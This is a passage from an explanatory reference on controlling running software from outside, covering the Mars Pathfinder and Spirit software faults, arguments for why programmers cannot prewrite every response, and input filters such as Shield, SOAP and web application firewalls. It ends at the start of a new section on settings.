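# Controlling running software by intervening from outside

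## What it means to intervene in a running program from outside

Intervening in a running program means changing its inputs, configuration or code from outside while it operates. An engineer does this when she blocks a harmful kind of request before it reaches a server, turns off a faulty feature, or loads corrected software into a machine that must stay in service. Controllers on Earth intervene in the software of spacecraft at other planets, and developers of AI models intervene in systems whose inner workings they only partly understand. Intervention is needed because programmers can write responses only to the situations they foresee, and others will arise while the program runs.

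### Code, state, input and configuration

A program's *code* is the instructions that the computer executes. Its *state* is everything it holds in memory, including half-finished calculations, messages in a queue, and a record of which part is waiting for which. *Input* is whatever reaches the program from its surroundings while it runs, such as an operator's command or a sensor reading. *Configuration* is the values that the program reads, such as a time limit in a settings file, that change its behaviour without changing its code. A program's next action can depend on all four, so two machines with identical code may behave differently.

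What counts as "outside" depends on where the system's boundary is. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which make up its environment. The system boundary separates the system from that environment. An operator, a second computer and a power supply can all be outside it.

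An *intervention* is a change that a person or controller outside the system's boundary makes to its inputs, configuration or code while it runs. The definition omits state because outsiders mostly change it indirectly, through a command, a restart or new code that rewrites it. An intervention enters through an *intervention point*, such as a setting, a filter in front of the program or a function that engineers can replace. A *built-in response*, by contrast, is behaviour that developers wrote into the program before it ran to handle a situation they foresaw, such as an error handler, a timeout or an automatic reset.

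### Three tasks and a lock on Mars

NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander touched down on 4 July 1997. In mid-July its computer began resetting itself. The second reset in just over three days cut off the transmission of a panoramic picture, according to the Associated Press' *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*. Glenn Reeves, who had led the lander's software team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gave the most authoritative explanation that December. His account, *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), goes through the failure task by task.

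A single processor controlled the lander under VxWorks, a real-time operating system from the company Wind River. Such a system divides the work into tasks and gives each a priority. It always runs the most urgent task that is ready, and when a more urgent one wakes, it suspends the one in progress. The lander's instruments sent their data over a shared connection, a bus, in a cycle that repeated eight times a second. Three tasks played a part in the failure:

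- The scheduling task set up the bus traffic for the next cycle. Apart from one task of the operating system itself, nothing on the lander had a higher priority.
- The distribution task gathered the results of each cycle and handed them to the tasks that needed them. It ranked third, behind the task for entry and landing.
- The weather task handled readings from the meteorological instrument. It stood with the other science work near the bottom.

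In each cycle of an eighth of a second, the bus traffic came first, and then the distribution task ran. Shortly before the next cycle, the scheduling task woke and checked that the distribution task had finished. This was a hard deadline, so any overrun counted as a failure.

Most tasks picked up their bus data from shared memory. The weather task instead received its data as messages through a channel called a pipe. To wait for messages it used an operating-system function named select, which keeps a list of the channels to wait on. Two tasks that edited this list at the same moment could corrupt it, so a lock guards the list, and only one task can hold the lock at a time. The failure then ran as follows:

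1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, medium-priority tasks became ready, and the operating system suspended the weather task to run them.
3. The distribution task woke and tried to send new weather data through the pipe. It needed the same lock, so it had to wait.
4. More medium-priority tasks ran. They had no use for the lock, but they outranked the weather task, which therefore could not run and could not let go.
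5. The scheduling task woke for the next cycle, found the distribution task unfinished and declared an error.

Engineers call this priority inversion: an urgent task waits for a minor one, which medium-priority tasks keep from finishing. The fault was rare because the weather task needed the lock only briefly and kept it longer only when it lost the processor. This could happen only while the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were under heavy load. Reeves's team had tested up to the best data rates it expected, but the rates from the Martian surface were higher. The team had seen the reset before landing but could not reproduce it, and put the entry and landing software first.

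### The reset and the repair

The built-in response to a missed deadline was to reset the computer. This restarted all the hardware and software, which freed the lock and kept the lander safe. It also ended whatever activities the controllers had commanded, so the rest of that day's work had to wait until the next day. The engineers who designed the reset had foreseen that a task might overrun, but not for this reason. The reset could handle a fault that nobody had predicted because it was triggered by the missed deadline, whatever the cause. However, it left the code and configuration unchanged, so the same fault could recur under the same workload.

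The controllers first planned to change the input by scheduling activities one after another, the Associated Press reported, which would lighten the load that triggered the fault. Meanwhile, engineers repeatedly ran the same set of activities on a copy of the system. The flight software contained a recorder that logged what the operating system was doing, including its handling of select. The log was too large for the lander to send home, but the engineers could retrieve it from the laboratory copy. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours and, according to Reeves's 1999 article *Priority Inversion*, also diagnosed it and identified the most likely fix in that time.

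The fix was priority inheritance, a rule under which a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task would then have outranked the medium-priority tasks while it held the lock, and would soon have released it. VxWorks already offered priority inheritance as an option. A global variable, a single value that applies across the whole program, determined whether the locks inside select used it, and on Pathfinder it was set to off.

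Reeves gives four reasons why changing one value was not a small thing. The most important is that the variable governed every lock of this kind that the software created from then on, and the start-up code offered no easy way to single out the one that had caused the trouble. Repairing that lock therefore meant changing the whole system, and nobody yet knew how the rest of the system would behave. Turning inheritance on might also slow the lander, since Wind River had deliberately left it off for speed, and select itself might work differently.

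Wind River's engineers investigated and expected the new option to cause little slowdown. They also expected it to leave the behaviour of select unchanged, provided that only one task ever waited on a given channel, which was true on Pathfinder. The JPL team used its own analysis and extensive tests to find out how the option would affect all the other locks, and finished both before changing anything on the spacecraft. The team found no adverse effect, and the change cured the fault.

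The best-known version of the story ends differently. It comes from Jones (1997), also titled *What really happened on Mars?*, which retold a conference talk by David Wilner, Wind River's chief technical officer. In that version, VxWorks included an interpreter that could execute C commands as they arrived. The engineers had happened to leave it enabled, and they sent up a short C program that switched the values in memory. Reeves replied eight days later that the interpreter was usable on the spacecraft, but his team had made the change through a separate patching process. Engineers sent up the differences between the software on board and the software they wanted, and a program on the lander, with many validation checks, modified the onboard copy. The team had also kept the debugging tools aboard deliberately, because it believed in flying exactly what it had tested. Reeves took some of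 the blame for the inaccurate version, because he had briefed Wilner without his notes and got the details wrong.

The accounts differ on other details too. Jones says every reset lost data, but Reeves explains that readings already in memory survived as long as the power stayed on. McHale (1997) writes in a trade-press report, *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch*, that the engineers raised the priority of the low-priority task. Inheritance has roughly that effect, but only while the task holds the lock. Reeves's account deserves the most weight on all these points because he ran the team that did the work.

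### Hard cases for the definition

An error handler is clearly a built-in response, however strange the fault that triggers it, because programmers wrote it beforehand and it runs without outside help. Pathfinder's reset is an example.

A killswitch, a setting that quickly turns off one function of a running system, is a less obvious case of intervention because it, like a built-in response, is written beforehand. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, describes something close to one. In January 2004 the rover Spirit fell into a loop of resets. Its file-handling software kept memory reserved for files it had already deleted, and eventually the memory ran out. A task that asked for more halted, a monitoring function detected the halted task, and the computer reset itself. Each restart rebuilt the same records from the rover's permanent storage and used up the memory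 again, so the built-in response kept the problem going. The controllers broke the loop with a command that made the software start without that storage. The command was already aboard as a debugging feature, written by people who knew nothing of this fault. People on Earth decided to send it after spending three days working out, from scraps of telemetry, which component to suspect. The command was an intervention point, and sending it was an intervention. If the software had included a rule to switch over by itself after, say, five resets, that would have been a built-in response.

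A restart is an intervention when an operator commands it, but a built-in response when the software triggers it, as Pathfinder's did, even if the computer goes through the same steps in both cases. *Pathfinder's Mars Landing* (Manning, 2013), an account by the mission's chief engineer, describes how controllers nearly commanded a restart just before the landing. The team had sent up improved landing software during the seven-month flight, and the old version was still on board. Half an hour before the lander was due to enter the atmosphere, an unexpected message about open valves suggested that the old version might be running. The controllers had barely ten minutes to command a reboot into the new version, and a needless reboot was itself a danger. The lander was not set up to report its version number, but only the new software padded its transmissions with the name of a colleague who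 had died that spring. The controllers found the name in the transmissions, so they did not reboot the computer.

Whether an automatic controller intervenes from outside depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. During the reset loop, Spirit's software could no longer shut the rover down at night, and the batteries drained. A separate battery control board then disconnected them, which turned the electronics off. This was an intervention if the system is the flight software, because an outside controller cut off its power source, which Avižienis and colleagues count as part of a system's environment. It was a built-in response if the system is the whole rover, because the designers had included the board to keep the batteries from emptying. Avižienis and colleagues meet the same ambiguity when they separate fault tolerance from maintenance. They say that maintenance involves an external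 agent, and give remote reloading of software as an example, but add that repair can count as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes the people who carry it out. Here the boundary is drawn around the program itself, so operators and separate controllers are outside it.

### The point and the occasion

Someone usually has to build an intervention point beforehand, but nobody has to foresee when or why it will be used. A programmer writing an error handler must decide in advance what condition triggers it and what action follows. With an intervention point, the programmer supplies only a means of acting, and someone who has seen what happened decides when to use it and for what.

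Pathfinder's engineers prepared ways to change its software from Earth. Woehr (1999), in *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves*, reports that the lander carried two copies of its control software and that the team could rewrite either one, but always kept one original untouched so that it had a clean version to start from. Reeves called patching in flight standard procedure and said, "You always build in the ability to change it." The engineers didn't need to know about the lock to prepare any of this. Spirit's designers also set aside time for intervention. When the software kept failing at start-up, it waited between fifteen minutes and an hour before each new reset so that controllers could step in and do whatever they decided was needed.

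Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, make a similar distinction between configuration and intervention for people who use automated machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that configuration depends on anticipating what users will need, while interventions typically meet needs that the automated system could not predict. They conclude that developers who allow for intervention can focus less on all the exceptions that might occur.

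The form of an intervention point limits what anyone can later do with it. Pathfinder's variable could switch priority inheritance on for all the locks in select or for none, so the engineers had to make a wider change than they needed. Outsiders also need some way to see what the program is doing, which the landing team got from a line of padding. An intervention point may also serve a purpose that its builders never advertised. Wind River had not documented the variable, so a customer who had never studied the source code might not have known that it existed.

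### Temporary intervention and lasting reconfiguration

Thomas Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) defines an intervention more narrowly, as something exceptional and temporary. It ends after a certain time or event, and the automated process carries on as before. A change that permanently alters the system is a *reconfiguration*. One of his examples is an office coffee machine with a knob for adding water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup and the next person gets the usual coffee. It is a reconfiguration if the new amount stays in force for everyone who shares the machine.

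Herrmann insists on the time limit because some truck drivers switch off the automatic braking system when a car merging from a slip road triggers it needlessly, then forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the system for a set period, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so. He also distinguishes this from an emergency stop, which shuts the process down completely and may require an awkward restart. The two kinds of change are still connected, because a driver who presses the button at every slip road has found something that needs reconfiguring.

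By this measure, spreading out Pathfinder's activities was an intervention, and changing the setting for its locks was a reconfiguration. Spirit's controllers did both. They intervened by commanding the rover to start without its permanent storage. The command lapsed whenever the electronics lost power, so they had to resend it each Martian day until they reconfigured the rover by erasing and reformatting the storage.

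This reference uses "intervention" for both temporary and lasting changes, and specifies which kind where the duration matters. Duration matters most to the users Herrmann writes about, who share a machine and need to find it as they left it. It makes no difference to what programmers must foresee. Pathfinder's programmers had predicted neither the day its controllers would rearrange its work nor the day its software would have to be patched.

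## Why not every response can be written in advance

To prepare a program for a situation, its programmers have to think of the situation, decide what the program should do, write the code correctly and check that it works. If they could do this for everything that might happen, nobody would need to intervene from outside. Five premises, ranging from simple arithmetic to a theorem of mathematical logic, suggest that they can't, but each is open to a serious objection. The argument as a whole is also open to a serious objection, because a single crude response, such as a restart, can cover far more situations than anyone could list.

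### There are too many situations

A program with 60 on/off settings has 2^60 combinations of settings, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A machine that tested a million combinations a second would take about 36,500 years to test them all. The number of combinations doesn't include the program's inputs and state, which also affect its behaviour.

But most of those combinations behave alike. The colour of a window, for example, doesn't affect how the program saves a file. If every failure depended on at most three settings, testers would only have to try every combination of values for every group of three. There are 34,220 such groups and eight ways to set each, which makes 273,760 cases. A single test covers 34,220 of these, because it gives every setting a value.

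Real failures tend to require only a few conditions. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used programs, most of which store or process data across many machines. About 90% needed no more than three input events, such as a file write, a lost connection or a configuration change. 98% could occur on three machines or fewer, and none depended on the particular contents of a user's data.

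This shrinks the task enormously, but one failure in ten still needed four events or more. Order also mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. Order alone would be manageable, since 60 kinds of event make only 216,000 sequences of three. The greater difficulty is that an event often has to meet a particular condition, such as a write to one particular block of data, and a system may hold millions of blocks. Yuan and colleagues give an example from HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of each block on several machines:

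1. A user uploads a block. The central server gives it the version number 100. Only one storage machine is running, so the server adds the block to a list of those that need another copy.
2. The user adds data to the block. The storage machine raises the version number to 101, but the list still has 100.
3. An operator starts a second storage machine. The central server tells the first machine to send it version 100. The first machine now has version 101, so it refuses, and goes on refusing.

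The block therefore never gets its second copy, and if the first machine breaks, the data may be lost. Each of the three events is routine and harmless by itself. Once someone has described the sequence, a programmer can easily write a response. But knowing that most combinations behave alike doesn't help anyone find the exception.

### Nobody can name them all

Unlike the 60 settings, the conditions in the world around a program cannot be listed completely. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The traveller needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However many requirements a programmer writes down, someone will think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*: a full statement of what an action needs to succeed would contain an impractical number of qualifications.

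In the paper's *Missionaries and Cannibals* section, McCarthy imagines giving someone an old puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat that holds two. The person suggests using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak, and later that a sea monster might swallow it. Ruling out any one of these possibilities takes only a moment, but it doesn't rule out the next one.

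McCarthy's remedy was a rule of reasoning he called circumscription. A programmer writes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and separately lists the known obstacles. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, so if none do, it concludes that the boat can cross. In another of his examples, moving one block onto another works unless something prevents it, such as something already on top of one of them. The program may have to withdraw its conclusion when it receives a new fact. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because in ordinary logic extra facts can only add conclusions.

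The phrase "unless something prevents it" covers the sea monster without mentioning it, but it only allows the program to go ahead when the program has no record of an obstacle. It doesn't specify what to do about one. If the boat has a leak that the facts don't mention, the program will conclude that the boat is usable and set off. Circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned matters, but McCarthy wrote that in life it is a rule of conjecture.

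Some of McCarthy's critics proposed using probabilities instead, since a bridge or a sea monster is merely unlikely. He replied that people settle on the normal case before they consider such possibilities, so they never list the outcomes to which they would assign probabilities. A programmer could still reserve a small probability for "anything else", which might help her decide whether to launch but not what response to write.

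### No general procedure can check the code

Programmers cannot rely on a tool to find every missing response, because no tool can correctly determine from any program's code whether the program will always behave as wanted. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

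The proof shows that such a procedure could also solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Suppose, for example, that a procedure could perfectly check whether a program doubles every number it receives.

1. Choose any program A and any input i. The question is whether A ever stops when it runs on i.
2. Write a new program, T. Whatever number T receives, it first runs A on i and ignores the result. It then returns double the number it received.
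3. If A stops on i, T doubles every number. If A runs for ever, T never reaches its last step and returns nothing.
4. Ask the checker whether T doubles its input. A yes means that A stops on i, and a no means that it doesn't.

The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no procedure can do this. If one existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicted. With small changes, Rice's construction works for any other property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

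The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program, and engineers need to check only the program they have. They can write it in a restricted form that is easier to check, or use a tool that rejects some good programs so as never to accept a bad one. They can also prove by hand, with a computer checking each step, that a particular program is correct. Researchers in Australia did this in 2009 for the roughly 9,000 lines of code in seL4, the central part of an operating system. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France did it for most of CompCert, a compiler, proving that its translation of programmers' code into processor instructions preserves the code's behaviour.

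These proofs show that large programs can be free of some kinds of error. But a proof shows only that, under stated assumptions, a program matches its *specification*, the written statement of what it should do. The first seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly. CompCert's proof was sound, but its description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions with numbers too large to fit. Testers found the mistake, and a later stage of the translation rejected the faulty instructions.

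A specification is therefore subject to the qualification problem too. Engineers would have needed a figure for the heaviest load to prove that Pathfinder's tasks would always meet their deadlines, but data rates on Mars were higher than they had expected. Proof is harder still for AI models, whose behaviour comes from training and has no comparable specification.

### Rarely used code is often wrong

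Even when programmers have foreseen a problem and written a response, the response may not work. Most of a program's code runs every day, so users soon notice its faults, but an error handler may first run years after someone wrote it, during an emergency.

To measure how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues drew 198 failures at random from the developers' records for five programs: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They kept only serious failures reported from 2010 onwards, and left out those that the same developer had reported and fixed, since these had probably come up in testing. Two people examined each failure separately and then agreed on its cause. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures.

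Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or lost their data. In 92% of these, the program had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. Wrong handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures. The developers had usually foreseen the error, since the code checked for it in all but one case.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler did nothing or only logged the error. When HBase divided a large table in two, for example, it first removed the old table's entry from its index. If the division then failed, the handler logged the error and carried on, and the data was lost. In another program, a handler containing little more than a reminder to finish it later brought down a group of 4,000 machines. One developer left a handler empty except for the comment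 "Will never happen", although a large enough number would have triggered the error.

These findings also suggest testing the handlers, a remedy that needs no outside intervention. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests or careful reading would have caught the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. They wrote a tool, Aspirator, that searches code for handlers that are empty, unfinished or too broad. In nine systems it found 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices, along with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 cases the team reported.

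Better testing would weaken this premise but not remove it. In 34% of the catastrophic failures, the handler contained a complex fault because its developers had not anticipated some kind of error. One HDFS client, a program that reads files from the system, was running on a computer with faulty memory, so almost every block it read looked damaged. It reported each copy as damaged to the central server, which accepted the reports without checking the copies. The server then marked healthy data as beyond recovery, and every other user lost access to it. The handler made sense for a damaged disk, but its developers hadn't considered that the fault might be in the machine reporting the damage.

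The percentages describe failures and can't show how many handlers are faulty. Correctly handled errors rarely appear in failure records, as Yuan and colleagues point out. The share also varies between systems. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of IBM's MVS operating system that attributed 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact failures to faulty error recovery. Both figures are far below 92%, but still large for code that seldom runs.

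### Testing cannot measure very rare failures

Programmers might accept some missing or faulty responses if they could show that these would almost never matter. For software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors, "almost never" has traditionally meant a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take to confirm such a low probability.

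If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, and its chance of failing stays constant, it will run for an average of 10^10 hours before it fails. To estimate that average, testers have to observe at least one failure. Running several copies side by side divides the waiting time by the number of copies:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
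| 1 | 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 10^6 hours, or about 114 years |

These figures are optimistic because an estimate based on a single failure is very unreliable. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

A team could instead fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed bugs. On the fitted line, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. The program would have reached the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

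Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Each version would then need only a feasible amount of testing. But programmers who work separately may still make mistakes on the same difficult case. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program received a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require as much testing as before. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a team that tested for a century would probably never see it happen.

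The argument depends on how often the system receives an input. If a test takes a tenth of a second, confirming the one-in-a-billion figure takes over a million years for a system that acts ten times a second, but 16 days for one that acts once a month. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The argument also depends on how reliable the system must be. If a program may fail once in 10,000 hours, running ten copies will produce a failure in about six weeks on average. The premise therefore applies to fast systems that must almost never fail, where no test can show that the built-in responses are good enough.

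### One response can cover every situation

All five premises concern responses to particular situations. A *generic response*, such as Pathfinder's reset, does the same thing whatever has gone wrong, so most of the premises don't apply to it. A program can restart, refuse a request that it doesn't recognise, or fall back to a *safe state*, in which it does little but can do no harm. The premises therefore show only that programmers cannot write a fitting response for each situation, not that some situations must go without any response.

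Generic responses stop software from doing some of its useful work. Pathfinder lost the rest of its day's work each time it reset. A restart doesn't remove the cause of a fault, so the working time lost depends on how soon the fault returns. If a server takes five minutes to restart, one fault a day takes up about a third of one per cent of its working time. If the fault returns a minute after every start, the server works for only one minute in six. A server that instead rejects every request it doesn't recognise is safe from strange requests, but it also turns away customers whose requests are unusual and harmless.

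A generic response can also do more damage than the error that triggers it. In 8% of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, developers had written a handler that caught many kinds of error and shut down the whole system for any of them. One such handler in HDFS was meant for storage machines whose software version didn't match the central server's, but it caught every other error too. When the central server had a brief fault, every storage machine shut down, although each could have tried again.

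Some systems have no harmless state to fall back to. Unlike a web server, which can stop at almost any moment, an aircraft's flight control software cannot stop in mid-air. Its designers need a fallback that keeps the aircraft flying, which is itself a complicated program. Generic responses work best where stopping does little harm and the fault is unlikely to return.

### Keeping a system working takes different responses

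The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described how many different responses a controller needs if it is to keep a system working. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives his law as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of different possibilities measured on a logarithmic scale. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of the controller's responses, and E the set of outcomes. K is the variety the system absorbs without any response, as a large water tank absorbs short interruptions in supply. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and two responses, and the system absorbs nothing. In base-2 logarithms, V(D) is 3 and V(R) is 1, so V(E) is at least 3 − 1 = 2. This means there will be at least four different outcomes however well the controller chooses, so it will sometimes fail if only one outcome is acceptable.

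The table applies this to an online shop with three possible disturbances and an operator who can make four responses from outside.

| Disturbance | Block the sender | Turn off the new feature | Restore the price file | Shut down the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sender floods the shop with requests | Service continues | Shop stays overloaded | Shop stays overloaded | No service |
| A new feature corrupts orders | Orders stay corrupted | Service continues | Orders stay corrupted | No service |
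| A damaged file gives wrong prices | Prices stay wrong | Prices stay wrong | Service continues | No service |

With the first three responses, the operator can keep the shop open whatever happens. If she cannot restore the price file, her only remedy for wrong prices is to close the shop. This is true even though she is outside the program, and even if she understands the problem perfectly.

The law doesn't cover the last column, where shutting down the shop gives the same outcome in every row. It applies only when the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, criticizes the law on similar grounds, calling it a "limited tautology" that could lead designers to overlook good controllers. Principia Cybernetica Web itself gives the example of a bacterium, which can only move about at random, more or less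 quickly, yet usually manages to find food and avoid poison. The bacterium can survive many wrong moves before a good one, but a shop that tried responses at random might corrupt a great many orders first. The law is therefore a good guide when a system has to keep working and there is little room for trial and error, but it doesn't apply to every kind of control.

### An outside controller has limits too

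The five premises imply that programmers cannot write a suitable response to every situation, at least for a complex program in an open environment. They leave open whether someone outside the program will handle the situations that the programmers could not.

Someone intervening from outside doesn't have to imagine a failure in advance, because she can see the one that has happened. The program's logs often contain good evidence of what led to it. For 84% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the log contained every event that led to the failure. But the evidence can be hard to find. Even when the team reproduced failures with as little other activity as possible, half of the failures produced at least 824 log messages.

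She also has to know which response fits the evidence. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* describes this knowledge as a map from each disturbance to the action that counters it. A thermostat's map has two entries, one for a room too cold and one for a room warm enough. Spirit's controllers had the right command available from the start, but they needed three days to work out which component to suspect. Sometimes there isn't time for diagnosis. Pathfinder's deadline came eight times a second, so the first response to a missed deadline had to be built in.

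Outside changes can also cause failures. A configuration change was one of the triggers in 23% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. Fewer than a third of those changes were mistakes, and the valid ones often turned on a rarely used feature. Adding a machine to a running system was a trigger in 15% of the failures, and a deliberate restart in 9%.

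## Changing a running program's inputs and settings

Someone outside a program can often change what it does without touching its code, either by blocking or altering an input before it arrives or by changing a setting that the program reads while it runs. This is usually quicker than a repair because nobody has to write and install new code, but it can also do harm quickly. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many of the world's websites, made a change to help protect its customers, and some of their sites failed for about 25 minutes.

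### Blocking a harmful input

A software company repairs a security flaw in its program by issuing new code, called a *patch*, which many users install late or never. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) explain in *Shield* that users hold back because a patch often requires a restart, its makers have had little time to test it, and it may be hard to remove. This caution had some basis, since Microsoft later revised the patches for ten of the 49 security bulletins it published in 2003, eight of those ten because of harmful side effects. But more than 90% of attacks at the time used flaws that were already known.

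Wang and colleagues proposed putting a filter in front of the faulty program until its users were ready to install the patch:

1. The program's maker describes the flaw in a small special-purpose language, specifying which messages could exploit it.
2. Users' machines load the description without restarting anything.
3. The filter, which sits between the program and the network, follows each exchange of messages until it reaches the point where the next message could do harm.
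4. The filter checks that message. If it matches the description, the filter drops it, shortens it or ends the exchange.

One of their examples is the flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 that was exploited by Slammer, a *worm* (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). SQL Server copied certain messages into a *buffer*, a fixed area of memory, without checking that they would fit, so a long message could overwrite the memory next to it. The filter needs only one rule, which drops any message that arrives at the database's network port 1434, has a first byte of 4, and is longer than 128 bytes.

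This rule describes the flaw, so it would also stop other worms that used the same flaw. Older filters searched for a sequence of bytes copied from a known attack. Attackers could evade them by changing those bytes, and nobody could write such a filter until an attack had begun.

Some flaws take several messages to reach. The filter for MSBlast, another worm, waits until a client has requested one particular function and the server has accepted. It then checks whether a later request declares a buffer larger than 1,023 bytes.

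A worm could have used twelve of the flaws in the 2003 bulletins, and Wang and colleagues judged all twelve easy to filter. Another 24 required a user to do something, such as open a malicious web page, and most of these were hard to filter. A web page can contain a script, and the filter might have to run the script to find out what it does, repeating much of the browser's work. Encrypted messages are also hard to filter, because the filter can't read them without the key.

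*Web application firewalls* apply the same idea to websites. The firewall receives each request first, compares it with a list of rules and forwards it only if it passes. When someone discloses a flaw in popular web software, the firewall's operator can add one rule and protect many sites whose owners haven't yet installed the patch. Checking every request takes computing power, but this has become less of an obstacle. In Wang and colleagues' test on a fast network, intercepting the traffic cut a server's throughput by 12%, and the filter cut it by a further 11%. *NetShield* (2010), a later system of the same kind, compared web traffic with descriptions of 794 flaws at 1.9 gigabits per second on one processor core.

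### Altering an input instead of rejecting it

A filter that rejects an input also discards whatever was useful in it. In *Automatic Input Rectification* (2012), Fan Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed changing a dangerous input into one that the program can process safely. Their system, SOAP, first learns what ordinary inputs look like:

1. It reads a collection of files that the program handles correctly and splits each into fields, such as a picture's width or its block of pixel data.
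2. It records limits for those fields, including the largest value of each number and the greatest length of each piece of text or data. It also records which numbers state the length of another field.
3. It compares each new file with these limits and passes on any file that stays within them.
4. If a field exceeds its limit, SOAP lowers the number or cuts the data short, corrects any stated lengths that no longer match, and checks again until the whole file is within the limits.

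Suppose a program displays pictures and needs four bytes of memory for each pixel. It multiplies width by height by four and stores the result as a 32-bit number, which starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295. A malicious file gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,385. The picture needs 4,295,229,440 bytes, but the program calculates 262,144, which is enough for exactly one row. The program then writes the other 16,384 rows over whatever is stored in the memory after it.

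If no picture in the collection was more than 4,000 pixels wide or 3,000 high, the rectifier lowers the width and height to those values. The program then reserves 48 million bytes, which is enough to hold the picture. This works even if nobody knows that the multiplication is faulty, whereas someone has to discover a flaw before writing a Shield rule for it.

Long and colleagues tested SOAP on five programs, including the media player VLC and Google's picture organiser Picasa. It turned files that exploited flaws in these programs into files that the programs processed correctly. The team also read the programs' code and concluded that no file within the learned limits could exploit those flaws. To measure how much content legitimate users might lose, they rectified harmless but unusual files and paid people online to compare the results with the originals. Rectification often preserved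 much of the content, and in many cases all of it.

This works best where people can tolerate some loss. Someone whose panorama is 12,000 pixels wide might get a cropped or distorted picture, which is probably better than none. But if a rectifier lowered a payment from 12,000 dollars to 4,000, the customer would rather have it rejected, because both sides might mistake the altered payment for the real one.

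### Where filters fail

The most common complaint about filters is that they block legitimate inputs. Even a low error rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose a website receives 50 million legitimate requests and 500 attacks a day, and its filter blocks every attack but also one in 10,000 legitimate requests. The filter will block 5,000 legitimate requests a day, ten times the number of attacks.

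Wang and colleagues identify two reasons a filter may wrongly block messages. The person who writes a rule may misunderstand the message format, which engineers can often discover by replaying recorded traffic through the filter. The filter may also block a message on all machines when it is dangerous only on those with certain settings, and this is harder to fix. The team's Slammer rule wrongly blocked none of the database maker's 36 test cases, but this was an easy test because that format has only 12 types of message.

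A filter can also miss an attack if it interprets an input differently from the program it protects. Suppose a payment request contains the field "amount" twice, first as 10 and then as 10,000. If the filter checks the first value and the program uses the last, the filter will approve a payment it should have stopped. An attacker can also send one message in several pieces, hoping the filter will mistake the second for a new message. Wang and colleagues' filter therefore tracks where each message begins and ends, even in an exchange it has already classed as harmless. To prevent such attacks, a filter must interpret messages exactly as the program does, so any mistake in copying the program's rules could let an attack through.

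The simplest mismatch occurs when a filter reads less of the input than the program does. Until December 2025, Cloudflare's firewall inspected up to the first 128 KB of each request, while Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, accepts 1 MB by default. An attacker could put the harmful part of a request after the first 128 KB.

Finally, a filter can break and make the service behind it fail too. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a faulty configuration of the safety filter for its Gemini AI models caused errors for nearly two hours in February 2026.

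### Settings and how they spread

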